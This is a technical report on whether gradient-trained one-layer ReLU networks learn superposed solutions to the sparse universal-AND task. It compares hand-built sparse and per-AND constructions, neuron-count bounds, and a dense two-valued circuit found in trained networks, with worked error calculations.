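# Whether gradient descent finds superposed solutions to sparse boolean AND tasks

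## The task and what would count as a superposed solution

A neural network computes in superposition when it evaluates more nonlinear functions of its input than it has neurons, which it can do only by using the same neurons for several functions. This makes trained networks harder to understand by inspection, because no single neuron computes a given function. One of the simplest problems for studying this is the universal-AND task. The input is a list of true/false values, only a few of them true at once, and a single layer of neurons has to make the AND of every pair available. Researchers have constructed weights that do this with far fewer neurons than pairs. Training might find those weights or another way to share neurons. It might also use each neuron for a single pair, or find a shortcut that scores well while computing few or no ANDs.

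Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) introduced the task in a research post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, and listed as an open problem whether small networks can learn it through training and how the learned algorithms differ from the hand-built one. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) raised the question again in the paper that grew out of the post, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, but answered it only with a proof about networks with random weights. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, mainly studied the minimum number of neurons such tasks need, but they also offered their constructions as testable hypotheses about trained networks. There is still no general answer. In a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that none of the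 constructions comes with a guarantee that gradient training finds it, and that the trained examples so far do not settle under which tasks and losses it would.

### One neuron per AND

The networks are small, with one hidden layer of d neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. That last step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), and it is the only nonlinear step in the network. A linear map, the readout, then produces each output as a weighted sum of the neurons' values plus a constant. Gradient descent starts with random weights and biases, measures the error on a batch of examples with a formula called the loss, shifts every weight and bias a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these last two steps many thousands of times.

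One neuron can compute the AND of two inputs. If v₁ and v₂ are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1) equals 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. So a network can always solve the task by giving every pair of inputs its own neuron, which takes m(m−1)/2 neurons for m inputs, or 4,950 for m = 100. This solution is exact and doesn't rely on sparsity, so it works even when all 100 inputs are true.

In the formal version of Hänni and colleagues, at most s inputs are true at once, and the aim is to find the narrowest hidden layer from which a linear readout can give every pair's AND to within a tolerance ε on every allowed input. The tolerance is needed because 1,000 neurons cannot compute all 4,950 ANDs exactly. The ANDs are linearly independent functions of the input, while linear readouts from 1,000 neurons and a constant span at most 1,001 dimensions. 1,000 neurons might still compute all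 the ANDs approximately. The hand-built solution (the sparse construction, in which each neuron reads a small random subset of the inputs) does this when the layer is wide enough.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on this problem, mostly with m = 100, d = 1,000 and exactly s = 3 inputs true in each example, which gives about five input pairs per neuron. The calculations below use the same values.

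### Storing features and computing with them

The word superposition first referred to storage. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass a list of features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features and reconstruct the list. When most features were present most of the time, the network kept as many features as the layer had dimensions and dropped the rest. When features were rare, it kept extra ones by assigning them nearly perpendicular directions. Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other's readout when they are present together, but this does little harm when features are rare because they seldom occur together.

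Adler and Shavit state that storing k sparse features this way takes on the order of log k neurons, and prove that computing k pairwise ANDs takes at least on the order of √(k log k), which is exponentially more. Their lower bound applies only when a network's inputs and outputs are both already in superposition and a single architecture must be able to compute any list of ANDs. They note that fewer neurons can be enough to compute the ANDs of all pairs of uncompressed inputs.

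The networks that Newgas trained have 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and 4,950 outputs. Each input could be stored in ten neurons of its own, but there are too few neurons to give each output its own. Newgas calls this "compressed computation" and reserves "computation in superposition" for networks whose inputs are already superposed. "Computation in superposition" is also used more broadly for any network that shares neurons to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which covers both cases.

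Elhage and colleagues also gave an early example of shared computation in a trained network. The network had to output the absolute value of each feature, with values now running from −1 to 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network that computes each absolute value separately needs two neurons per feature, and training produced that arrangement with three features and six neurons. They then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values separately. Each neuron was used for one feature when features were dense, but when features were sparse enough, neurons were used for several and the network approximated absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

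They also traced how some of this sharing worked. One neuron takes in two features with unequal weights, say 2 and −1/2, and its output weights have the reciprocal sizes, 1/2 and 2. The first feature therefore interferes strongly with the second feature's output, while the second barely affects the first's. Another neuron lowers the second feature's output only when it would otherwise be wrongly positive, and a final ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero.

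The absolute-value experiment is limited evidence about ANDs for two reasons. The universal-AND readout is linear, so it has no final ReLU to remove negative errors. The experiment's loss also gave the i-th feature a weight proportional to 0.8 to the power i, so all the features after the first 20 together carry only about 1% of the total weight. The experiment shows that training can lead neurons to share work, but it is much weaker evidence about whether training would spread a layer evenly over thousands of equally weighted functions.

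### Why the outputs must be close to 0 and 1

If an output counts as correct whenever it falls on the right side of a cut-off, AND needs no nonlinear hidden computation. The sum vᵢ + vⱼ − 1.5 is positive when both inputs are true and negative otherwise, so AND is linearly separable. A hidden layer of 100 neurons can copy the 100 inputs, because ReLU(v) = v when v is 0 or 1, and the readout can then form all 4,950 sums. This network gets every pair right on every input, at any sparsity, with about one neuron for every fifty pairs, even though its ReLUs only pass the inputs through unchanged. The hidden layer can be somewhat smaller when inputs are sparse, because sparse inputs survive some compression and the sums can tolerate some interference while staying on the correct side of the cut-off.

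Requiring actual values closes the loophole if the tolerance is tight enough. The table compares a dedicated neuron with two versions of the additive readout.

| True inputs in the pair | AND | vᵢ + vⱼ − 1.5 | (vᵢ + vⱼ)/2 − 0.25 | ReLU(vᵢ + vⱼ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The rescaled version in the fourth column is never off by more than 1/4, and no additive readout does better. If the other inputs are held fixed, an additive readout's outputs for "both true" and "neither true" have the same sum as its two outputs for "one true". For the correct answers, these sums differ by 1, so the sizes of the four errors must total at least 1, and at least one error must be 1/4 or more. A worst-case error below 1/4 therefore shows that the hidden layer has computed something nonlinear.

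The exact values matter even when the cut-off gives the right answer, because later layers compute with them. Suppose a later neuron needs the number of true ANDs among "v₁ and v₂" and "v₃ and v₄". If it adds two additive readouts, the total depends only on how many of the four inputs are true, so it is the same when only v₁ and v₂ are true (correct total 1) as when only v₁ and v₃ are true (correct total 0). Hänni and colleagues prove more generally that a flat boundary can separate some features perfectly even though no further layer of neurons can make their AND separable, because the margin at the boundary may be arbitrarily thin. Features that a readout recovers to within a small ε do not have this problem.

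Using a cut-off is fine in itself. Shi and colleagues observe that any readout whose error stays below 1/2 gives perfect answers after a cut at 1/2. But a readout can give perfect answers after the cut even if its error is 1/2 or more.

### Three true pairs out of 4,950

When three of 100 inputs are true, 3 pairs have both members true, 3 × 97 = 291 have exactly one, and 4,656 have none. A network that outputs 0 for everything gets 4,947 of the 4,950 outputs right, or 99.94%.

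The same imbalance affects ordinary squared error. Summed over the outputs, the error of a network that always outputs zero is 3. The naive baseline computes as many outputs exactly as its neurons allow and ignores the rest. With 1,000 neurons it computes 1,000 of the pairs, and its expected error is about 2.39. A network that shares neurons and spreads its error evenly over all 4,950 outputs beats that only if its typical error per output is below about 0.022. That is hard to achieve with about five pairs per neuron, and a network trained on this loss could well do better by abandoning most of the pairs.

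Newgas changed the weighting so that the three kinds of pair contribute equally to the loss. An error on a pair with both inputs true then counts 1,552 times as much as the same error on a pair with neither true, and an error on a pair with one true input counts 16 times as much. The argument for this is that the readout stands in for the rest of a larger network that would use many of these ANDs, where the true cases would matter out of proportion to their frequency. That seems reasonable, but it greatly loosens how accurate sharing has to be to be worthwhile. Averaged over the three kinds of pair, the naive baseline's squared error is now about 0.27, so a sharing network beats it with a typical error of up to about 0.5. Under the original weighting, sharing had to be accurate to 0.022 for the same task and number of neurons.

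Reweighting also changes which baseline is most easily mistaken for a real solution. The all-zero network now scores badly, at 1/3, but the best additive readout scores 1/18, or about 0.056, even though it computes no ANDs. A trained network could therefore beat both the all-zero network and the naive baseline by a wide margin while only adding up inputs. Newgas found such additive circuits when too many inputs were true at once.

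### Four tests

A claim that gradient descent found a superposed solution has to survive all of the following.

1. The network has more outputs than neurons. For all pairs of 100 inputs this means fewer than 4,950 neurons, since from that width on a neuron for every pair would solve the task exactly.

2. The error is low on all outputs, and not only on some. An average over outputs can look good because the network serves a fifth of the pairs perfectly, so the errors need reporting pair by pair, separately for true and false cases, and as values without a cut-off. An error of 1/4 is what an additive readout achieves for free.

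3. The neurons are shared. This calls for a look at the weights, or for an intervention such as switching off one neuron and checking whether many ANDs get slightly worse or one disappears. A good loss is not enough. Shi and colleagues recount a case from a related task in which a network with 50 neurons beat the naive baseline on 100 functions, and later experiments connected the advantage to a linear mixture of the inputs that the set-up had unintentionally added to the target.

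4. The trained hidden layer is responsible, and not the readout alone. In the networks of Newgas the hidden layer has 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 weights. The readout has ten million, because it lists each pair in both orders and leaves a slot for each input paired with itself. A readout of that size can extract a lot from a layer that has learned nothing, and Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer of random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable to within a small error. The natural control is to freeze the hidden layer at its random starting values, train only the readout, and compare the errors.

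## Hand-built networks that compute all pairwise ANDs

Hänni and colleagues choose the hidden weights of the sparse construction at random. Each weight is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and every neuron has a bias of −1. After the ReLU, a neuron outputs 0 when at most one of its inputs with weight 1 is true, 1 when two are true, and 2 when three are.

An output of 1 means that two of the neuron's inputs are true, but it doesn't identify which two. To compute the AND of inputs i and j, the readout therefore averages the outputs of all neurons that read both i and j. If i and j are both true, all of these neurons fire. Otherwise, one of them fires only if it reads enough other true inputs. This rarely happens to many of them at once, because each neuron reads its own random subset of the inputs.

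An input's code is the set of neurons it connects to, and a pair's code is the set of neurons that both its inputs connect to. With 100 inputs, 100 random input codes therefore determine all 4,950 pair codes.

### A worked example

With m = 100, d = 1,000, s = 3 and p = 0.1, a neuron reads about 10 inputs, an input's code has about 100 neurons, and a pair's code has about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 neurons. Suppose inputs 7, 23 and 61 are true.

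The AND of the pair (7, 23) is true. Each neuron in the pair's code gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 from the pair itself. With probability 0.1, it also reads input 61, which adds another 1. The expected readout is therefore 1.1, as when nine neurons output 1 and the tenth outputs 2.

In the pair (7, 40), only input 7 is true. It brings each neuron in the code to 1 − 1 = 0, the firing threshold, so any other true input that the neuron reads adds a full 1. The two candidates are 23 and 61, each with probability 0.1, so the expected readout is 0.2.

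Neither member of the pair (40, 88) is true, and a neuron fires only if it reads at least two of the three true inputs. It reads exactly two with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, in which case it outputs 1, and all three with probability 0.001, in which case it outputs 2. The expected readout is therefore 0.027 + 0.002 = 0.029, and the readout is exactly 0 for about three quarters of such pairs.

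For general s and p, the three expected readouts are 1 + (s − 2)p, (s − 1)p and sp − 1 + (1 − p)^s. The readouts get worse quickly as s grows. With s = 10 and p still 0.1, they are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.35, because most neurons connected to a true input are above their threshold and the layer behaves more like a plain sum.

These are averages over the random choice of weights, and the readouts of any particular network vary around them. With ten neurons in a code, the readout for a pair with one true member has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Code sizes also vary, so about 50 of the 4,950 pairs will have three neurons or fewer. There is roughly a 19% chance that at least one pair has none, in which case its readout has no neurons to average.

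How good is this? It depends a lot on the yardstick:

- If the loss gives equal weight to pairs with two, one and no true members, the average squared error is about 0.027. The best additive readout gets 0.056 and the naive baseline gets 0.27, so the sparse construction wins clearly. Subtracting a constant 0.1 from every readout brings its error down further, to about 0.015.
- Under ordinary squared error, summed over all 4,950 outputs, the same averaging readout scores about 35. A network that always outputs zero scores 3. Small errors on thousands of false pairs swamp everything else.
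- In the worst case the readout is bad. A pair with ten neurons usually has two other inputs that three or four of those neurons also read. If exactly those two are true along with one member of the pair, the readout is around 0.7 when it should be 0. The additive readout is never off by more than 0.25.

So at this size the construction works fairly well on average but gives no useful guarantee. One could reasonably expect a trained network with m = 100 and d = 1,000 to improve on it.

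### Smaller probabilities and wider layers

The interference comes from neurons in a pair's code that also read other true inputs, and its expected size is proportional to p. Lowering p reduces the interference but also leaves fewer neurons in each code. At d = 1,000 and p = 0.05, pairs have an average of 2.5 neurons each, and about 400 pairs have none. Keeping the average at ten neurons per pair requires a layer of 10/p² neurons, which grows as p falls.

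| p | Width for ten neurons per pair | Both true | One true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.029 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | 25,000 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

Halving the interference takes four times as many neurons. For m = 100 this soon stops being worthwhile, because 4,950 dedicated neurons compute every AND exactly. But the expected readouts in the table don't depend on the number of inputs, so 4,000 neurons would do as well on average with 10,000 inputs, which have almost 50 million pairs.

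Ten neurons per pair isn't enough for a guarantee, however small p is, since a single stray neuron moves the average by 0.1. The codes have to be large enough to keep the error small for every pair at once. More pairs mean more chances for a large error, so the required code size grows with log m.

### The theorem for plain inputs

Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√d, so a pair's code has about dp² = log⁴m neurons. About dp³ = log⁶m/√d neurons read the pair and one further input, and about dp⁴ = log⁸m/d read the pair and two further inputs. Dividing these counts by the size of the pair's code gives the interference. When one input in the pair is true, the interference is at most on the order of s²·log²m/√d. When neither is true, it is at most on the order of s³·log⁴m/d, which is smaller once the layer is wide.

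Their first theorem follows from these counts. For fixed s and large m, a layer of only Õ(1/ε²) neurons solves the task to within ε on every allowed input. The tilde means that powers of log m are left out, and the width in the proof is of order log⁸m/ε². For large enough m, this is far fewer neurons than pairs.

"Large enough" matters because the bound is asymptotic and the logarithms are big. With m = 100 and d = 1,000, the recipe gives p = 0.67 (using natural logarithms), so each neuron would read two thirds of the inputs and the readouts would be useless. The recipe reaches p = 0.1 only at about 45,000 neurons, nine times as many as one neuron per pair. For a million inputs, Shi and colleagues put log⁸m at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, using base 2. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and the unstated constant taken to be 1, dividing by ε² gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times the number of pairs.

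The construction needs far fewer neurons than that, because the proof uses larger logarithmic factors than necessary. Its own worst-case error estimate, log²m/√d at fixed s, would already allow a width of order log⁴m/ε². A direct count also gives a smaller width. With a million inputs, s = 3 and p = 0.02, ten million neurons give each pair a code of about 4,000 neurons. A Chernoff bound then shows that, almost certainly, no other input connects to more than 5% of any pair's neurons. Every readout is therefore within 0.1 of the right answer on every allowed input, with about 50,000 pairs per neuron. For m = 100 and a tolerance of 1/4, the same calculation gives more than 100,000 neurons. Sharing neurons with a worst-case guarantee takes fewer neurons than dedicating them to individual pairs only somewhere above several hundred inputs, at least with this readout and this way of counting.

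The dependence on ε is close to the best possible. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves a lower limit on interference when a linear map reads F quantities out of d dimensions. If the map reads each quantity at its correct size, the largest interference is at least √((F − d)/(d(F − 1))), or about 1/√d when F is much larger than d. The theorem concerns stored features, but it also applies to the ANDs. The readouts for the 4,950 inputs with exactly two true values form a square table, which should have 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. But 1,000 neurons and a constant can only produce a table of rank 1,001, so by the theorem some readout must be off by at least about 0.027, however the weights are chosen or trained. This limit is still far below the 0.25 of the additive readout.

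The idea extends to ANDs of n inputs. The bias becomes −(n − 1), so a neuron fires when at least n of its inputs are true. The probability p rises to log²m/d^(1/n) so that groups of n inputs still have neurons in common. Hänni and colleagues state a width of Õ(n/ε²) for this version.

### Inputs that are themselves in superposition

When the inputs are already in superposition, Hänni and colleagues first apply an approximate decoder, which estimates each input from its direction, and then apply the sparse weights to the estimates. Both steps are linear, so they combine into a single weight matrix.

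The paper gives two different widths for this construction. The formal statement, in the second theorem and the appendix, is Õ(√m/ε²), but the abstract and the caption of the first figure give Õ(m^(2/3)). Shi and colleagues use the √m version for the all-pairs task and keep the exponent 2/3 for a different theorem in the same paper, about deep networks that emulate a whole boolean circuit. Those networks have width Õ(m^(2/3)s²), alternate AND layers with layers that reduce accumulated error, and may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

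A rough noise estimate suggests that the exponent is 2/3 rather than 1/2 for the sparse weights as described. The decoder's estimate of each input has an error of about √(s/d), and a neuron adds up about pm of these estimates, so its total error is about √(pms/d). The probability p can't go much below 1/√d, or some pairs would have no neurons. Ignoring logarithms and s, the total error therefore stays small only when d^(3/2) is larger than m, so the width must be at least m^(2/3). A width of √m may still be possible with other weights, because the paper's corollary on random dense weights allows m to be any fixed power of d. For a million inputs, √m is 1,000 neurons and m^(2/3) is 10,000, ignoring logarithms.

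The discrepancy matters little for Newgas's trained networks. Their inputs are not compressed, so the relevant theorem is the one for plain inputs.

### One code for each AND

Adler and Shavit study a more general task, in which the network must compute the ANDs of k specified pairs and no others. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition, at most two inputs are true at once, and the answers must be exact.

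For inputs that appear in only a few ANDs, each AND gets its own small random code, with on the order of log k neurons, whereas the sparse construction gives codes to inputs and uses their overlaps. Both inputs in the pair connect to every neuron in the code with weight 1, and the bias is again −1. If both inputs are true, each neuron in the code outputs 1. If only one is true, the pair contributes 1 − 1 = 0 and each neuron outputs 0. The readout averages over the code.

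Interference can arise because an input that appears in several ANDs connects to all of their codes. Suppose "1 and 2" has the code {5, 17, 40}, and "1 and 3" has the code {8, 17, 62}. If inputs 1 and 3 are true, neuron 17 fires along with 8 and 62, and the readout for "1 and 2" is 1/3 instead of 0. With larger codes, one shared neuron changes the readout less.

The full network wraps this in a few more steps:

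1. A linear map estimates the separate inputs from their compressed form.
2. A second linear map routes the estimates to the codes of their ANDs, and the ReLU removes everything at or below the threshold.
3. Another linear map averages each code and packs the resulting ANDs into a new compressed form.
4. Further ReLU steps turn values of at most 1/4 into exactly 0 and values of at least 3/4 into exactly 1.

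Adjacent linear maps are multiplied together in advance, so the finished network contains only d × d matrices. The last step removes the error completely, so any number of these blocks can follow one another. The sparse construction on its own has no step that removes the error.

Routing by AND fails when an input appears in too many ANDs. Adler and Shavit put the boundary at k^(1/4) ANDs per input. An input at the boundary connects to about k^(1/4)·log k neurons. In a layer of √k·log k neurons, two such inputs share about log k neurons by chance, which is as many as an intended code contains. Beyond the boundary, accidental overlaps outnumber intended ones. Adler and Shavit therefore switch to random input codes for pairs of heavily used inputs. Each input connects to each neuron with probability k^(−1/4), and they read each AND from the overlap between its two inputs' codes. Pairs that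 combine a heavily used input with a lightly used one need a mixture of the two methods, and some need an extra neuron that shuts this part of the network down when two very heavily used inputs are true together.

In the all-pairs task, every input is on the heavy side. With m = 100, each input appears in 99 ANDs, and the boundary is 4,950^(1/4), or about 8.4. The connection probability is 0.12, close to the 0.1 of the worked example, so the two papers recommend nearly the same hidden weights for this task, though they started from different problems. Hänni and colleagues also move toward giving each AND its own random set of neurons when only a chosen list of ANDs is wanted.

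### Upper and lower bounds

Adler and Shavit's construction uses O(√k·log k) neurons, O(k·log²k) parameters and a constant number of layers. For larger s, their method makes many copies of the network and distributes the inputs among them at random, so that each true pair ends up alone in some copy. This increases the width by a factor of order s·2^s·log m, which is already about 110 for s = 3 and m = 100 if the constant is 1.

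Their lower bound comes from counting. It applies to any single architecture that can compute every ordered list of k ANDs when given suitable parameters. The same k ANDs can be listed in k! orders, and each order is a different function because the outputs appear in different places. Each function needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(k!) bits, which is on the order of k·log k. A network with a constant number of d × d matrices and a constant number of bits per weight holds on the order of d² bits. So d must be at least on the order of √(k·log k), and the construction is within a factor of √(log k) of this. The bound holds even if the network is wrong on up to nearly half of a test set containing one input for each listed AND. It doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the network is trained.

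For all pairs of m inputs, √(k·log k) grows slightly faster than m, while Hänni and colleagues need only a power of log m when the inputs are not in superposition. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different problems.

The main difference is that the all-pairs task has only one possible set of ANDs, so the parameters only have to specify their order. Changing the order rearranges the rows of the readout but doesn't affect the hidden layer, so the counting argument puts no limit on the hidden layer in this task.

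The papers also measure network size differently. Hänni and colleagues count hidden neurons and leave out the readout, which has a row for every pair. Newgas describes the nonlinear neurons as the scarce resource in this set-up. Adler and Shavit must fit everything, including the outputs, into d × d matrices. The conflict disappears once the readout is counted. For m = 100, specifying an order takes about 53,600 bits, and the readout in the worked example has about 49,500 nonzero weights, each of which can connect to any of 1,000 neurons.

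Shi and colleagues point out that the difference between approximate and exact answers explains little of the gap, because applying a cut-off to a close enough approximation gives the exact answer.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third kind of width, the size d of the stored vector. It finds that between 2 and 16 times s·log m dimensions are enough to get all pairwise ANDs right when s is large but log s is much smaller than log m. The multiple depends on the error criterion and the choice of threshold. Each AND has its own threshold unit reading from the stored vector, which is the additive readout with a cut-off. The inputs share dimensions, but no two ANDs share a neuron, so the result describes how many dimensions are enough to store the inputs for later use.

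### Fingerprints in trained weights

If gradient descent found one of these circuits, it should be visible in the weights. The table lists the signs to look for, along with those of dedicated neurons for comparison.

| Solution | Weights into one neuron | Neurons shared by two inputs | Effect of switching off one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neurons | Two large, the rest near zero | One if the pair is served, otherwise none | One AND disappears |
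| Sparse construction | Equal and positive for a random subset, the rest near zero | About dp² for every pair | All pairs in the subset get slightly worse |
| One code per AND | Equal and positive for both members of several listed pairs | Many for listed pairs, chance level for the others | All ANDs whose codes include the neuron get slightly worse |

In the worked example, a neuron is used for about 50 pairs, and switching it off lowers the readout of a true pair by about 0.1. Activity also helps distinguish the sparse construction from other layers. With three true inputs, about 28 of its 1,000 neurons fire, while a layer of 1,000 dedicated neurons would have fewer than one firing on average. In a layer that only copies or adds up its inputs, neurons would stay on the linear part of the ReLU whenever they carry any signal.

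Some of these signs need careful interpretation. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its readout weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. A trained neuron of the sparse type could therefore have weights of 0.3 and a bias of −0.3, so the relevant test is whether the bias is about −1 times the typical nonzero weight. Training also rarely produces exact zeros, so the weights should form two clusters, one near zero and one well above it. The readout is the weakest evidence because a trained readout can put negative weights on neurons outside a pair's code to cancel interference. It may look nothing like a plain average even if the hidden layer closely matches the construction.

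We can distinguish the sparse construction from codes for individual ANDs only in a task that requires some pairs and not others. Two inputs that each use 20 neurons in a layer of 1,000 share 0.4 neurons on average by chance. An overlap of 15 for a required pair, and none for the other pairs, would therefore be strong evidence that training had built a code for that AND. The all-pairs task doesn't allow this comparison because it requires every pair. Adler and Shavit report that later experiments with selected ANDs did find inputs routed to shared neurons in this way in small trained networks.

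## What trained networks do on the all-pairs task

Gradient descent finds a shared circuit for the all-pairs task that differs from the hand-built one. In the networks Newgas trained, every neuron reads all 100 inputs, assigns each input one of two weights, and contributes to all 4,950 ANDs. Newgas calls this the Binary Weighted Circuit. This report calls it the dense two-valued circuit, because its density most clearly distinguishes it from the sparse construction.

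Newgas first described the experiment in a post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* (2025), and the paper followed four months later. The post includes a few runs that the paper leaves out.

### How the networks were set up

The network computes y = ReLU(Wv + b) and then z = Ry + c, where v is the list of inputs, y holds the neurons' outputs and z holds the estimated ANDs. Training adjusts W, b, R and c together. R is large enough that only the number of neurons is limited. The standard setting is m = 100, d = 1,000 and s = 3. Newgas also varied d between 20 and 10,000 and tried less sparse inputs.

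Newgas drew the s true inputs of each example uniformly at random. The loss is the root-mean-square (RMS) error and counts the three kinds of pair equally. Newgas also applied weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of their squares.

Each network trained for 6,000 epochs of 10,000 batches. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three true inputs out of 100, so each combination appeared in training hundreds of times at the very least. The experiment therefore tests which solution training reaches when data and time are close to unlimited, and has little to do with generalizing to unseen inputs. The post describes the two-valued weights as emerging with enough overtraining, so a network stopped earlier might look much less tidy.

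### Two weights per neuron

In a trained network, neuron i gives each input an upper weight uᵢ with probability pᵢ and a lower weight lᵢ otherwise. Typical values are u = 0.1, l = −0.25 and p = 0.75, so about 75 of a neuron's 100 inputs get a weight of 0.1 and the rest get −0.25. Newgas found no pattern in which inputs get which weight.

The neurons' values of u and l are tightly clustered, and for each neuron up + l(1 − p) is close to 0 (0.0125 with the typical values). A randomly chosen true input therefore barely changes a neuron's total on average, although each one moves it substantially up or down.

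The paper is a little inconsistent about p. It describes the balance between the two weights as roughly even and at one point writes p ≈ 0.5, but it gives 0.75 as the representative value. Its calculations use 0.75, as do those below.

To show how close the weights are to having exactly two values, Newgas plots the deviations neuron by neuron and computes a similarity score for whole weight matrices across many settings of d and s. The score is 1 for a perfectly two-valued matrix, but its definition prevents it from falling below 0.75, and weights spread evenly between a neuron's smallest and largest value would still score 0.875. The plots of individual neurons are therefore better evidence than a high score.

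Training seems to end up with two-valued weights when s, the number of true inputs, is fixed. In one of the post's extra runs, Newgas mixed training examples with different values of s, and the weights no longer fell neatly into two values. Newgas's explanation is that different weight values work best at different s. In another run, Newgas forced the weights to be two-valued from the start, with some smoothing so that gradients could still flow. This run converged more slowly than training the whole matrix, even though it had very few free parameters.

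### Four classes of neuron

Each neuron gives each input one of two weights, so for any pair of inputs, v₁ and v₂, the neurons fall into four classes.

| Class | Weight on v₁ | Weight on v₂ | Share of neurons | Number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | p² = 0.5625 | about 562 |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | p(1 − p) = 0.1875 | about 188 |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | p(1 − p) = 0.1875 | about 188 |
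| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | (1 − p)² = 0.0625 | about 62 |

A neuron's class depends on the pair. A typical neuron, with 75 upper and 25 lower weights, belongs to class A for 2,775 pairs, to B1 or B2 for 1,875, and to C for the remaining 300.

To show how a linear readout computes the AND from these classes, Newgas ignores all other inputs for the moment and sets every bias to 0.05. If only v₁ is true, a class B1 neuron outputs ReLU(0.1 + 0.05) = 0.15. If both inputs are true, its total is 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.1, so the ReLU outputs 0. The other entries are calculated the same way.

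| Output of | Neither true | Only v₁ true | Only v₂ true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Class B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Class C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is exactly AND, which can't come from adding up inputs alone. Without the ReLU, A + C would equal B1 + B2 in every column, because each side contains each weight on each input once, so the combination would always be 0. The 1 appears because the ReLU sets the negative totals of B1, B2 and C to zero.

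In the formula, A stands for the average output of the class A neurons, and likewise for the other letters. With 1,000 neurons, a class A neuron gets a readout weight of 4/562, or about 0.007. The weights for B1 and B2 are about −0.021, and the weight for C is about 0.064. The trained readout weights follow a similar pattern. When Newgas picked two inputs in a network with 2,000 neurons and plotted each neuron by its weights on them, the neurons clustered in four corners. Neurons in the class C corner had larger readout weights than those in the class A corner.

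The same hidden layer also supports functions other than AND. As long as the outputs of the four classes are linearly independent, each truth table on two inputs, including XOR, is a linear combination of them. The same holds for three inputs, which give eight classes, though Newgas notes that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs.

### What the third true input does

The truth table leaves out the other true inputs, which Newgas treats as random noise. For s = 3, we can instead work out their effect case by case, because there are few cases with the typical weights and a bias of 0.05.

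If a neuron has the upper weight on all three true inputs, its output is 3 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. If it has the lower weight on one of them, its total is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0, so it outputs 0. More lower weights make the total negative, and the output is still 0. Each neuron therefore fires unless at least one true input is among the 25 to which it gives the lower weight. This description is not in the paper, and it depends on the illustrative bias.

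Suppose again that inputs 7, 23 and 61 are true. For the pair (7, 23), neurons in B1, B2 and C output zero, because each has the lower weight on 7 or 23. Neurons in A fire if they also have the upper weight on 61, which happens with probability 0.75. Their average output is 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.2625, and the readout averages 4 × 0.2625 = 1.05.

For the pair (7, 40), neurons with the lower weight on input 7 are silent. The rest are in class A or class B1 and differ only in their weight on input 40. Input 40 is false, so that weight has no effect and both classes fire at the same rate. The readout subtracts one class from the other, which leaves 0 on average. For (40, 88), neither weight has an effect, so all four classes fire at the same rate and again cancel.

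This cancellation is the circuit's main strength. It works for any bias, any activation function and any number of other true inputs, because the weight on a false input has no effect. In the sparse construction, the readout for a pair with one true member averages 0.2 instead of 0.

Only random variation remains, because the neurons in different classes don't have exactly the same weights on the other inputs. With 1,000 neurons, the standard deviation of the readout is about 0.03 when both members of a pair are true, 0.06 when one is and 0.12 when neither is. It is largest when neither is true because all four classes are then active, including the 62 neurons of class C, which have large readout weights.

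The squared error, averaged over the three kinds of pair, is about 0.007. Lowering the factor of 4 to 3.8 brings the average of 1.05 down to about 1 and reduces the error to about 0.005. The best additive readout has an error of 0.056, and the naive baseline has 0.27. A trained readout can do at least as well on the same hidden layer, because it isn't restricted to one weight per class.

However, the circuit depends heavily on how Newgas weighted the loss. Under ordinary squared error summed over all outputs, the readout above would have a loss of about 64, compared with 3 for a network that always outputs zero. Shrinking its outputs by the best possible factor reduces the loss to about 2.85, which is still worse than the naive baseline's 2.39. The circuit also has no worst-case guarantee. With a standard deviation of 0.12 and hundreds of millions of combinations of input and false pair,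 some readouts are almost certainly off by more than 0.5.

Newgas does not explain the typical values, but the same description suggests where they come from. A single lower weight is just enough to silence a neuron when it cancels the s − 1 upper weights and the bias. At s = 3 this gives −(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05) = −0.25, the typical value. If this is where the values come from, the ratio between the two weights should change with s, which would fit with the two values blurring in the run with mixed examples.

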